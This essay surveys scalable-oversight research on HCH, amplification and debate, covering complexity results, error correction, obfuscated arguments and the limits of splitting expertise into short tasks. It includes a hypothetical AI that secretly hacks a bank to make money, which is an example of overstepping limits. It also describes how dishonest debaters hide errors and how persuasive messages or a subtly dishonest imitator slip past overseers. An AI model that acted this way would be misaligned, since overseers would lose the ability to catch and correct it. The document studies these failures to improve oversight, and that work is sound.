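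With recursion, no worker needs to hold the full state of a computation. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger used this to show that HCH can solve every problem in EXP even if workers exchange only plain text of polynomial length. The tape may now be exponentially long, so no worker copies it. A worker asked, for example, "what symbol was the machine reading at step i?" asks other workers a few questions about the machine at step i − 1. Those workers ask about step i − 2, and so on down to step 0, where the answer is known. The questions stay short because even an exponentially large step number takes few digits to write. For example, 2^100 has only 31 digits.

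The tree for this proof can be exponentially deep, but the tree for a Boolean formula has only one level per variable, plus the top. Yang and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a language model that can call itself on subtasks, each with a fresh context. With deep recursion, the model can do computations whose length is exponential in the size of one context. If subtasks can't create subtasks of their own, the advantage over summarising disappears.

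Depth also leads to repeated work. If each answer needs two answers about the previous step and workers don't share results, a 20-step computation takes over a million calls, even though Hubinger's scheme involves at most 441 different questions. Storing answers for reuse, as Ought suggests, removes the repeats. But 441 is 21², so the work still grows with the square of the number of steps, while Christiano's targets for universality allow only a constant multiple.

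Pointers are references that let a worker pass on stored data without reading it. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could read in 15 minutes. With pointers, a worker can hand the two halves of the list to others and have someone merge the results. Workers can also store a Turing machine's tape as a chain of linked cells, so each worker reads and changes only the current cell. Each step of the machine then takes one call, and memory is no longer limited. Hubinger calls HCH with pointers "strong HCH" and proves that it can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some computer program can always answer correctly.

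| Scheme | What workers pass on | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | nothing | P |
| Iteration | notes of polynomial length | PSPACE |
| Recursion, polynomial depth | questions and answers of polynomial length | PSPACE |
| Recursion, exponential depth | questions and answers of polynomial length | EXP |
| Recursion or iteration with pointers | references to data of any size | R |

### Knowing that a decomposition exists

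Yang and colleagues conclude that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. This is much weaker than the decomposability assumption, because the pieces are single steps of a program that solves the problem. Whoever writes the workers' instructions must already have that program, and nobody has one for deciding which of two transit designs is better.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that a problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose engineers have no good way to calculate a wind turbine's efficiency until an AI invents a method. The calculation may have been in P all along, and all the difficulty may have been in inventing the method, which complexity classes don't measure.

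In principle, a tree could also search for the missing program by trying every program up to some length. But its workers would need to recognise a good program. They could do this for sorting a list, because the output is easy to check. For the tasks IDA is meant for, the search doesn't help unless the checking can be broken into steps that people know how to do.

Training raises a similar problem. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. They study debaters who receive a series of questions and have to learn how the judge decides. After each debate, the debaters see only the verdict, not the true answer. In some of these problems, debaters who cooperate learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who try to beat each other never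 learn them. The usual proofs don't capture this because they assume both debaters already know how the judge will decide.

### Real people and trained models

Polynomial time is a poor description of what people can do. As another commenter on Hubinger's post noted, multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no person could do it. People can, however, solve small logic puzzles from a family that is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest in NP. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas a worker with 15 minutes has a fixed limit.

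People also make mistakes, and H doesn't. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and doubted whether people could reliably check logical statements containing words they don't understand. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is supposed to see the correct answer after each guess, showing it k wrong answers adds only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

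Some newer models include human error in the mathematics. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone who uses the method has to supply both rates. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a large recursive computation that consults people at the ends of its branches. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no known right answer. The rate is especially hard to estimate because, as UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda notes, people's biases tend to be similar across judges and over time, so asking more people may just repeat the same mistake.

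A third commenter on Hubinger's post argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in general, so nobody can build the optimal models that the proofs describe. A safety argument that covers only those optimal models doesn't apply to the ones people actually train. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared the proofs to showing that a learning algorithm would converge given unlimited data and computing power, which is worth knowing even though no real system meets those conditions. Hubinger agreed that real models need separate guarantees, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the methods.

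Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI will solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They expect its advantage over people to come mainly from having learned more about the world. For example, AlphaFold may do well on a problem that is hard in general because it has learned which cases occur in nature. A tree of workers that can carry out any program still lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it.

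One way to narrow the gap between theory and practice is to assume less powerful debaters. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes earlier work on "doubly-efficient" debate, in which both the debaters and the judge run in polynomial time. The debaters no longer need unlimited computing power, but the judge still needs a reliable way to check individual steps.

### Long chains and large inputs

Some computations are hard to divide because each step needs the result of the one before. Hubinger's EXP proof shows that a tree can follow such a computation, but the tree may need as many levels as there are steps, and so as many rounds of IDA.

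Debate can use the same repeated halving that settles the prime count. Alice and Bob can narrow a dispute about a billion steps to a single step in about 30 rounds, but they must already know the intermediate results. The method therefore checks a long computation but doesn't speed it up.

Irving and colleagues found that the shortcut fails for simulations with random events. In a traffic simulation, for instance, Alice could choose the random events so that each minute looks plausible but the whole day is extremely unlikely. Bob could not point to any single false step. One could fix the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues thought real models probably couldn't learn to play that version.

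They also questioned whether debate can combine many pieces of evidence. If the pieces simply add up, as the prime counts do, Bob can challenge one part of the total. But if the importance of one piece depends on several others, it is less clear that focusing on one part will give the right answer.

Large inputs cause a separate difficulty because, as Yang and colleagues note, recursion can't make a call's context shorter than the text that call has to read. If one sentence in a long document decides a question, some worker has to find that sentence before the tree can use it. Pointers let workers divide the document among themselves, which works well if the sentence is recognisable on its own. But if its importance only becomes clear beside another sentence 300 pages away, someone has to know which two passages to bring together.

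## Errors that build up or stay hidden in a decomposition

The complexity proofs assume that workers never make mistakes. Real workers do, and a large decomposition gives them many opportunities to make them. If each step is right 99% of the time and an answer depends on 1,000 steps, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Redundancy can fix this. Suppose five workers do each step independently and the majority decides. A step now fails only if at least three workers are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 steps, so all 1,000 steps succeed about 99% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a large enough majority is almost certainly right if voters make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time. An online note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, cites a language-model system that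 used voting to complete a million steps without an error.

### When copies share their mistakes

The workers in IDA are copies of one model, so a question that misleads one copy may mislead them all. In the table below, each worker is still wrong 1% of the time, but all five make some of those mistakes together.

| Share of mistakes that all five workers make together | Chance that all 1,000 steps succeed |
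|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.004% |

Adding voters doesn't reduce the shared mistakes. With a million copies instead of five, the chance in the third row would still be about 37%.

These shares are only illustrations, and the main argument for expecting shared mistakes is a thought experiment. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. One copy might have a destructive urge on one day in a million, and the others would outvote it. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. He therefore treats chance failures and consistent failures as separate problems, which he calls reliability amplification and security amplification.

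### Reliability amplification

A majority vote only works if answers match. Three planners might propose three good transit designs with so little in common that none gets a majority. In 2016, Christiano suggested a more general scheme in which three agents, drawn at random from the same source, talk to each other and each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

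If each of three agents independently has a 1% chance of being bad, at least two are bad about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the group chose among the agents at random, the failure rate would stay at 1%. If the two good agents could limit a single bad agent's chance of being chosen to one in ten, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3%.

The good agents must recognise good proposals better than chance. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no voting scheme can reduce the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad agent could persuade the others to make a mistake they can't detect. In a long task, choosing one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands,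 so the agents need to develop a shared plan that any of them can continue.

Amplification also reduces reliability before this remedy can improve it. Suppose an answer depends on ten subanswers and is bad if any of them is bad. A 1% failure rate then rises to about 9.6%, and the remedy only brings it down to 2.6%, even with perfect recognition among good agents. The next model is therefore less reliable than the last. But if the original rate is 0.1%, it rises to about 1% and then falls to 0.03%. In this example, the loop improves reliability only if the initial failure rate is below roughly a third of a percent.

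Overseer errors do less harm when a model is trained on rewards than when it is trained to imitate. If an overseer gives the wrong reward 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training still discourages very bad actions.

### Obfuscated arguments

None of this helps if nobody can recognise the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that this had happened repeatedly in debates between people.

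The debaters argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions. The researchers wanted judges who could reason well but knew less physics than the debaters, so they accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. In each round, the debaters stated their claims and objections, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. The researchers also closed several loopholes. For example, a dishonest debater could use a vague term and decide later what it meant, so the researchers put questions about the term to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the point where the debater used it.

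Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that nobody involved can find. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

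A simplified recipe from formal logic shows how this works. Suppose F is false, and a debater wants to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C, which gives four claims, one of them false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one.

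An honest debater may know for other reasons that F is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't rule against every long argument, because an honest one can look the same, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about it. If the judge checks a few steps at random, they will probably all be correct whether the argument is sound or flawed. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell sound arguments from flawed ones without checking so many steps that the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments.

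Decomposition can fail as a way to *check* answers even when a sound decomposition exists, because someone who sees only a few branches can't tell it from an unsound one. Similarly, if a tree in IDA includes subquestions the model can't answer reliably, it may give a wrong answer without any branch looking suspicious. Training will then teach the next model that answer.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They doubted that many important decisions could be justified this way. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a conclusion even if the expert cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

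The trials give examples of the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. The researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 discussion, Barnes said the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

### Debating the probabilities

One formal response is doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023. The debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then inspect each step, so the debater has nowhere to hide a mistake. But the full argument may be far too long to write, and exploring only part of a tree was attractive mainly because it avoided that work.

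Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the tree but change who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
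3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A trusted random process draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains points, on average, if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues there.
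6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the protocol scores Bob's final estimate against that judgement.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false one. Here he can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one where he is badly wrong, but the one she picks is probably true, in which case his 90% estimate that it is true is only ten percentage points too low. If she does the same one level down, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little by hiding the mistake.

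Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her score low, on average over many questions, with computation comparable to hers. Bob's computation is guaranteed to be comparable only if Alice splits claims into a few parts, because the bound on his work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

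### Which arguments are stable enough

The same rules make some true arguments impossible to defend. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is almost right, but his position implies that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can't point to a large error in his estimate for any single subclaim.

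The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim from its true value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For the 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. An earlier preprint's definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

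A claim about a body of research can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples in a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice marks every subclaim true or false. Bob can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim she marked wrongly, even if he doesn't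 know which ones are wrong.

Over d levels, Bob's chance of catching Alice is at least 1 in ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, five levels and ρ = 4, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repeats would give him a 95% chance of catching her, even though the complete tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints. With ρ = 50, the minimum falls to about 1 in 313 million. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

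Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. This limits how much work debate can save. For instance, a step-by-step computation naturally splits into two halves that must both be correct, so ρ is 2 at every level. A billion steps take 30 levels, and 2^30 is about a billion, so random sampling saves no work over checking every step.

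How many real arguments are stable is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that conclusions in science and law often rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and that people should distrust an argument that fails if any one of its many imprecise judgements is wrong. That seems right for the drug example. But a computer design has no backdoor only if every component is clean, and an argument that checks the components one at a time is maximally unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument, so several independent tests of the whole design might be enough, if such tests exist.

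Barnes was impressed by the 2025 proof but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought it didn't solve the examples from the original report. She also thought it was easy to find things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it has learned without seeing any translations.

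Published tests don't yet settle the matter. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small experiment on a related method with one prover and no opponent. The experiment uses majority votes over partial views of 50 images. The researchers selected these images because they met the method's robustness requirement. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept that doesn't show whether more complex computations meet that requirement. It also notes that the verifier could have estimated the majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views.

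### Messages that spread through the tree

In a very large tree, workers may also pass on some errors more readily than correct answers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection in 2022 in a deliberately one-sided attack on decomposition that drew mainly on human organisations. He imagined a worker deep in HCH who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker passes the message up the tree. Messages like this compete at every level, and those that reach the top are the ones workers are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true. This memetic selection can happen without any worker having bad intentions.

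The size of the tree makes this more serious. Among 10^30 workers, an event with a probability of one in 10^20 per worker happens about ten billion times. The tree's depth also selects strongly for messages that workers tend to pass on. A message that each worker passes on half the time has about a one in 10^30 chance of climbing 100 levels, while one that each worker passes on 99% of the time has a 37% chance. This selection favors true messages if workers pass them on because they have checked them. But a worker who leaves out contrary evidence may produce a more persuasive message, and Wentworth expected people to do this by reflex.

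Wei Dai replied that economists usually blame conflicts of interest when organisations fail, and that copies of one well-meaning person would mostly lack such conflicts. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough. Wentworth answered that he had seen serious coordination problems even in companies of about 20 people with broadly shared goals. Rohin Shah accepted that selection effects could become a major problem, but saw little real-world evidence that they alone would make teams of agents useless. He added that developers can work out one careful procedure and use it for every copy, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee.

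Another participant suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to supervising the rest. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do this supervision too, and that designing the supervision looked about as hard as aligning an AI.

Experiments would provide a check from outside the tree. One commenter proposed a version of HCH in which workers have a laboratory and can test a large share of their subanswers. Loading a sample would then expose a persuasive but false claim about a material's strength. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if workers could run such tests, although they might still avoid tests that they expected to prove them wrong. Experiments would also help less with questions like the choice of transit design, which no quick test can settle.

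### Limiting what each worker sees

Christiano had already raised a similar concern in *Universality and security amplification*, warning that a group puts selection pressure on the patterns that spread through it and that these patterns could come to pursue their own goals. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this if applied to whole groups, but he found the problem confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

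Security amplification aims to make a group harder to manipulate than any of its members. Christiano's method is meta-execution, in which no worker reads the whole input. Suppose a sentence contains a phrase that makes a person behave badly. Instead of the sentence itself, a worker might receive "a sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer, and ask other workers about individual words. For a persuasive argument, the question might be "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" An attacker then has to get the dangerous text reassembled in front of some worker.

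This only works if questions become simpler as workers split them. Christiano treats a question as simpler if it is more likely to come up when questions are picked at random. One way to pick is to take a random question and then a random subquestion of it. Many questions lead to "When did [a] happen?", including ones about the causes of the Great Depression and the effects of the Spanish flu, so it is more likely to be picked and counts as simpler. If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent when more than about 32 equally likely parents could have produced it. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition, but hoped that a better one would support the same argument.

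The simplest questions must also be safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions a year, and more if each attempt produced a batch. He was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no successful attack on a careful overseer, but not that 10^30 would contain none. He later added that meta-execution could not work by itself, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

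Restricting what workers see also removes some of their abilities. A translator who never sees a whole French sentence will translate it less well, and if the task is split finely enough, the group may know only to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if the group can learn to use outside sources of knowledge, including human experts. He leaves open whether enough of these restricted workers could still form arbitrarily capable groups.

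## Arguments about whether expertise and insight can be split into short tasks

Doubts about what short-lived workers can achieve together apply even if each worker has a whole day and may read anything. In 2018, Yudkowsky published a list of objections to Christiano's plan, interspersed with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan, but he couldn't see how a great many people who each work briefly could jointly understand something that none of them understands, unless they were blindly running a program.

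### People who work for one day

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described a large team as people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man doesn't, so he can't use Chinese to order the food he likes. In the same way, if kind people each carry out one step of a program without knowing what the program is for, their kindness has no effect on what it does.

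Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. It uses information about how the error curves in different directions without writing out the full table of curvatures, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. He imagined workers who each have one day, know only arithmetic at the start, and are clever enough to learn algebra by the end. He asked how any number of them could invent this method. Acceleration is an everyday picture of a second derivative, but he knew of no similar picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. He compared the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The machine might produce the method, but the dog couldn't tell whether anyone was using it for good or evil.

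Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts can behave badly. He argued that bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so a team can stay safe if it becomes more capable without introducing them. He thought the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so he asked Yudkowsky for simpler tasks on which their predictions differed.

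Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition adds ability without limit. He imagined a network that chooses slightly better Go moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let it run from there, and repeat. If the original network's play stops improving after a while, this procedure stops improving too, because the network has no outside measure of which moves win. Christiano accepted that amplification can't beat letting the person think for as long as they like. He expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even when each has only a short time.

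Some long tasks can clearly be divided. One defender of the idea gave the example of choosing where to live. With 200 cities, 20 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features per neighbourhood, copies of the buyer could make 80,000 small judgements, combine them by neighbourhood and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs. But this task is easy to divide because one person's report on a neighbourhood's safety doesn't change what another needs to know to judge its prices. Learning calculus is harder to divide because later lessons are unintelligible without the earlier ones.

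### Small flaws in the copies

Yudkowsky saw great promise in exact imitation because an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, while a system trained to win a person's approval may learn to manipulate them. If someone trains an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily check that the program works, but they will find it much harder to check that it doesn't also make the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals.

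Whether an inexact copy keeps this advantage depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano known to be slightly less intelligent and otherwise identical, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could be harmful in any way that people fail to notice. He also argued that exact imitation takes more ability than outperforming the original. For example, imitating the style of Shusaku, a 19th-century Go master, well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. An AI that learns to imitate people might therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

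Yudkowsky worked through how hard it could be to catch a dishonest imitator. Suppose the tree sends a quadrillion messages and an attacker needs to alter only a billion of them. An AI that predicts what the workers would write can then shift one millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Each time a real person does the task, the evidence against this AI grows by a factor of only about 1.000001. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about seven million samples. If each sample takes a person a day, that is about 19,000 years of daily work. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had this right.

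Christiano thought better mathematics could probably reduce the samples to a small fixed number per dishonest predictor. By then he was pessimistic about the method for other reasons, and he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and ways to find or rule out inputs that make the model behave very badly. The copies could then make many mistakes without working towards harmful goals. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed.

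### Experience, formal knowledge and insight

Christiano answered the claim that some abilities can't be divided by separating a skill from the capacity to acquire it. A scientist has learned from years of experiments, and may be able to use that knowledge only when thinking about a whole hypothesis at once. Amplification can't recreate this knowledge without contact with the world, but Christiano had never expected it to. The tree needs a good policy for learning from data, which it can then apply to new evidence. He cares about whether HCH would reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour in the limit if the person had never trained for the task.

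This reply narrows the objection. If a tree of people who have never seen a patient can't diagnose one without medical evidence, that shows little about universality. But universality fails if no such tree, however large, can learn from medical records to diagnose as well as an experienced doctor. The reply also assumes that suitable evidence exists outside the expert's head and that the tree can gather it safely.

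Christiano argued differently for calculus. He said that anything people can write down formally can be distributed across many workers, and that intuition mainly lets an expert reach quickly what they could reach slowly by following the formal rules. This is convincing for using calculus, but less so for inventing it, because at that point nobody has written down the rules.

Christiano would replace a flash of insight with a search in which some workers generate huge numbers of ideas and others evaluate them. The evaluators have to be hard to fool, because a search that large may turn up an idea that persuades them but isn't good. He thought evaluating ideas would usually be easier to decompose than inventing them.

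### An exercise from a book nobody has studied

Whether workers with 15 minutes each can use a subject that takes years to learn depends on what they can pass to one another. Suppose the workers know school algebra but no linear algebra, and one of them is given a pointer to a textbook and asked to find the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Worker | Question received | Answer returned |
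|---|---|---|
| A | the exercise | 3 |
| B | What does the book mean by an eigenvalue of this matrix? | A number λ for which multiplying the matrix by some pair (x, y), not both zero, gives (λx, λy) |
| C | What does the book say you get when you multiply this matrix by (x, y)? | (2x + y, x + 2y) |
| D | For which λ do 2x + y = λx and x + 2y = λy have a solution where x and y are not both zero? | 1 and 3 |

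Worker A combines the answers from B and C into a question for D, who needs only school algebra to answer it. D can rewrite the equations as y = (λ − 2)x and x = (λ − 2)y, so (λ − 2)² = 1. Beyond this algebra, the tree needs only the definition and the multiplication rule. No worker learns what eigenvalues are for, and D never sees the word.

Now suppose the exercise is to prove that every 3×3 matrix of real numbers has a real eigenvalue. The proof needs two facts: the matrix's eigenvalues are the solutions of a cubic equation with real coefficients, and every such equation has a real solution. Anyone who sees both facts together can finish the proof in a minute. But cubic equations don't appear in the exercise, so a worker who asks "what do cubic equations have to do with this?" has already had the main idea. A student who has worked through the book will probably think of it unprompted.

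If the books contain 500 such facts, workers could try all 124,750 pairs. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 31,000 hours, which is a lot of work for one exercise but easy for HCH. If a proof needs ten facts, there are about 2.5 × 10^20 combinations. Search is then practical only if workers can recognise that two or three of the facts are promising before they have the rest, and this ability is much of what mathematicians spend years acquiring.

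Some concepts may also be too large for one session. If a definition uses three unfamiliar terms, each defined using three more, and so on, the eighth layer alone has 6,561 terms, assuming none repeat. That is more than most people can read in 15 minutes. Workers can avoid this by leaving most terms unexplained and relying on a short list of their properties, as D effectively did. But Christiano recognised in 2016 that this leaves a serious problem. He imagined people who had never learned calculus writing a good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. No single person would understand the theory, yet together they would have to explain it correctly. He thought the most interesting obstacle to amplification was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

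In the discussion of Yudkowsky's objections, another participant argued that creative research often has this form. A researcher remembers what they have tried, why it failed and what one failure suggests about other approaches. If reading a record of all this takes a week and each scientist has only a week, nobody has time to add anything. Christiano replied that workers can divide this kind of memory. One worker might hold one constraint on a theory while a colleague holds another, and a worker who needs a result from a different branch can have others recompute it. Recomputing is slow, but training uses only the answers. He asked for specific examples of knowledge that can't be divided this way. The general relativity textbook is a candidate, though nobody has shown that dividing it is impossible.

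### How much an overseer may read

Much of this debate depends on how much each worker sees. The researcher William Saunders distinguished two versions of the overseer, the person who answers questions in amplification. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else on unread, as in Christiano's meta-execution.

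The limits on input size are severe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the 100 million inputs that Christiano considered fairly safe cover only two-word phrases, and the 10^30 he considered unsafe cover phrases of about seven words. For greyscale images with 16 shades, the same limits allow about six and 24 pixels respectively. Saunders pointed out that one could record the person's response to every permitted input and replace the person with a lookup table. So anyone who doubts that a task could be done by consulting such a table a huge number of times should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

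| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | whatever fits in 15 minutes to a day | a few words or pixels at a time |
| Skill available | common sense and much unspoken know-how | only what survives in tiny questions |
| Main danger | a persuasive input corrupts one copy and spreads | the group becomes too literal or gets stuck |

Wei Dai argued that the skills lost when work is split into small pieces include being helpful. Translators can't fully explain how they translate, and people may be equally unable to explain how they work out what someone means, or how they weigh a request against that person's wider interests. An overseer built from small pieces would take words too literally. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?". Together, these innocent-looking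 questions can lead the group to pursue a mistaken model of the user's values, even when the user tries to correct it.

In the discussion, Wei Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that would be easy enough to avoid. He had argued earlier that a system can be safe with only a basic grasp of human values, as long as it knows that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control. Wei Dai argued that judging what counts as staying in control may itself need skills that are lost when work is split into small questions.

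How much is lost also depends on the task. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. A debater might say it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then support the claim about an ear's shape by pointing to two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. Wei Dai replied that people can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to say what differs, so an honest debater might know the answer but have no claim to begin supporting it with.

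Christiano sketched how workers could recover the meaning of a 20-word sentence about restless schoolchildren by answering small questions. They split the sentence in two at every possible place, list plausible meanings for both parts, and ask which combinations make sense. They then do the same with each part. There are about 1.8 billion ways to keep splitting a 20-word sentence in two until only single words remain, but it contains only 210 different phrases, so storing answers would remove most of the repetition.

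The harder problem is that the workers now need explicit knowledge of linguistics, whereas a neural network can learn to translate from pairs of sentences. Wei Dai noted that amplification might therefore require a model to master a subject harder to learn than the skill people want. Christiano acknowledged this as a general restriction on the method. Mistakes would also be difficult to correct. If a customer rejects a translation, ordinary training adjusts the whole network, while correcting a tree requires finding which of its many small judgements went wrong. Saunders suggested tracing the error back from the final answer through each subquestion, but Wei Dai saw several difficulties, including that an answer could have gone wrong in more than one way.

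### A minimum amount of time and context

There may be a threshold of time and context above which groups of copies of one person can learn anything and below which they get stuck. For computation alone, the threshold is so low that the dog in Yudkowsky's example would meet it, since workers with pointers can run any program. The dispute is over how much time and context workers need to also discover the right program and judge what it is doing. Yudkowsky doubted that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. Another participant in the discussion thought a week might be enough for a scientist to absorb earlier progress and add to it, but half an hour far too short.

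How much work a chain of workers can do depends on the time each one needs to catch up. Suppose every worker must read all the earlier notes, and ten minutes of new work produces notes that take one minute to read. If each worker has 15 minutes, the chain can do only 150 minutes of new work before reading fills the whole session. If each has eight hours, the limit is 80 hours. The limit rises in proportion to the length of the session, with no threshold at which it jumps.

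In the other model, a good index lets each worker read only what is relevant, and reading time grows by one minute each time the store of notes doubles. Starting from one page, workers with 15 minutes can build up about 33,000 pages before they run out of time, and workers with 30 minutes can build up about a billion. A small increase in session length makes such a large difference that there is, in practice, a threshold. The model closer to real research probably differs between subjects.

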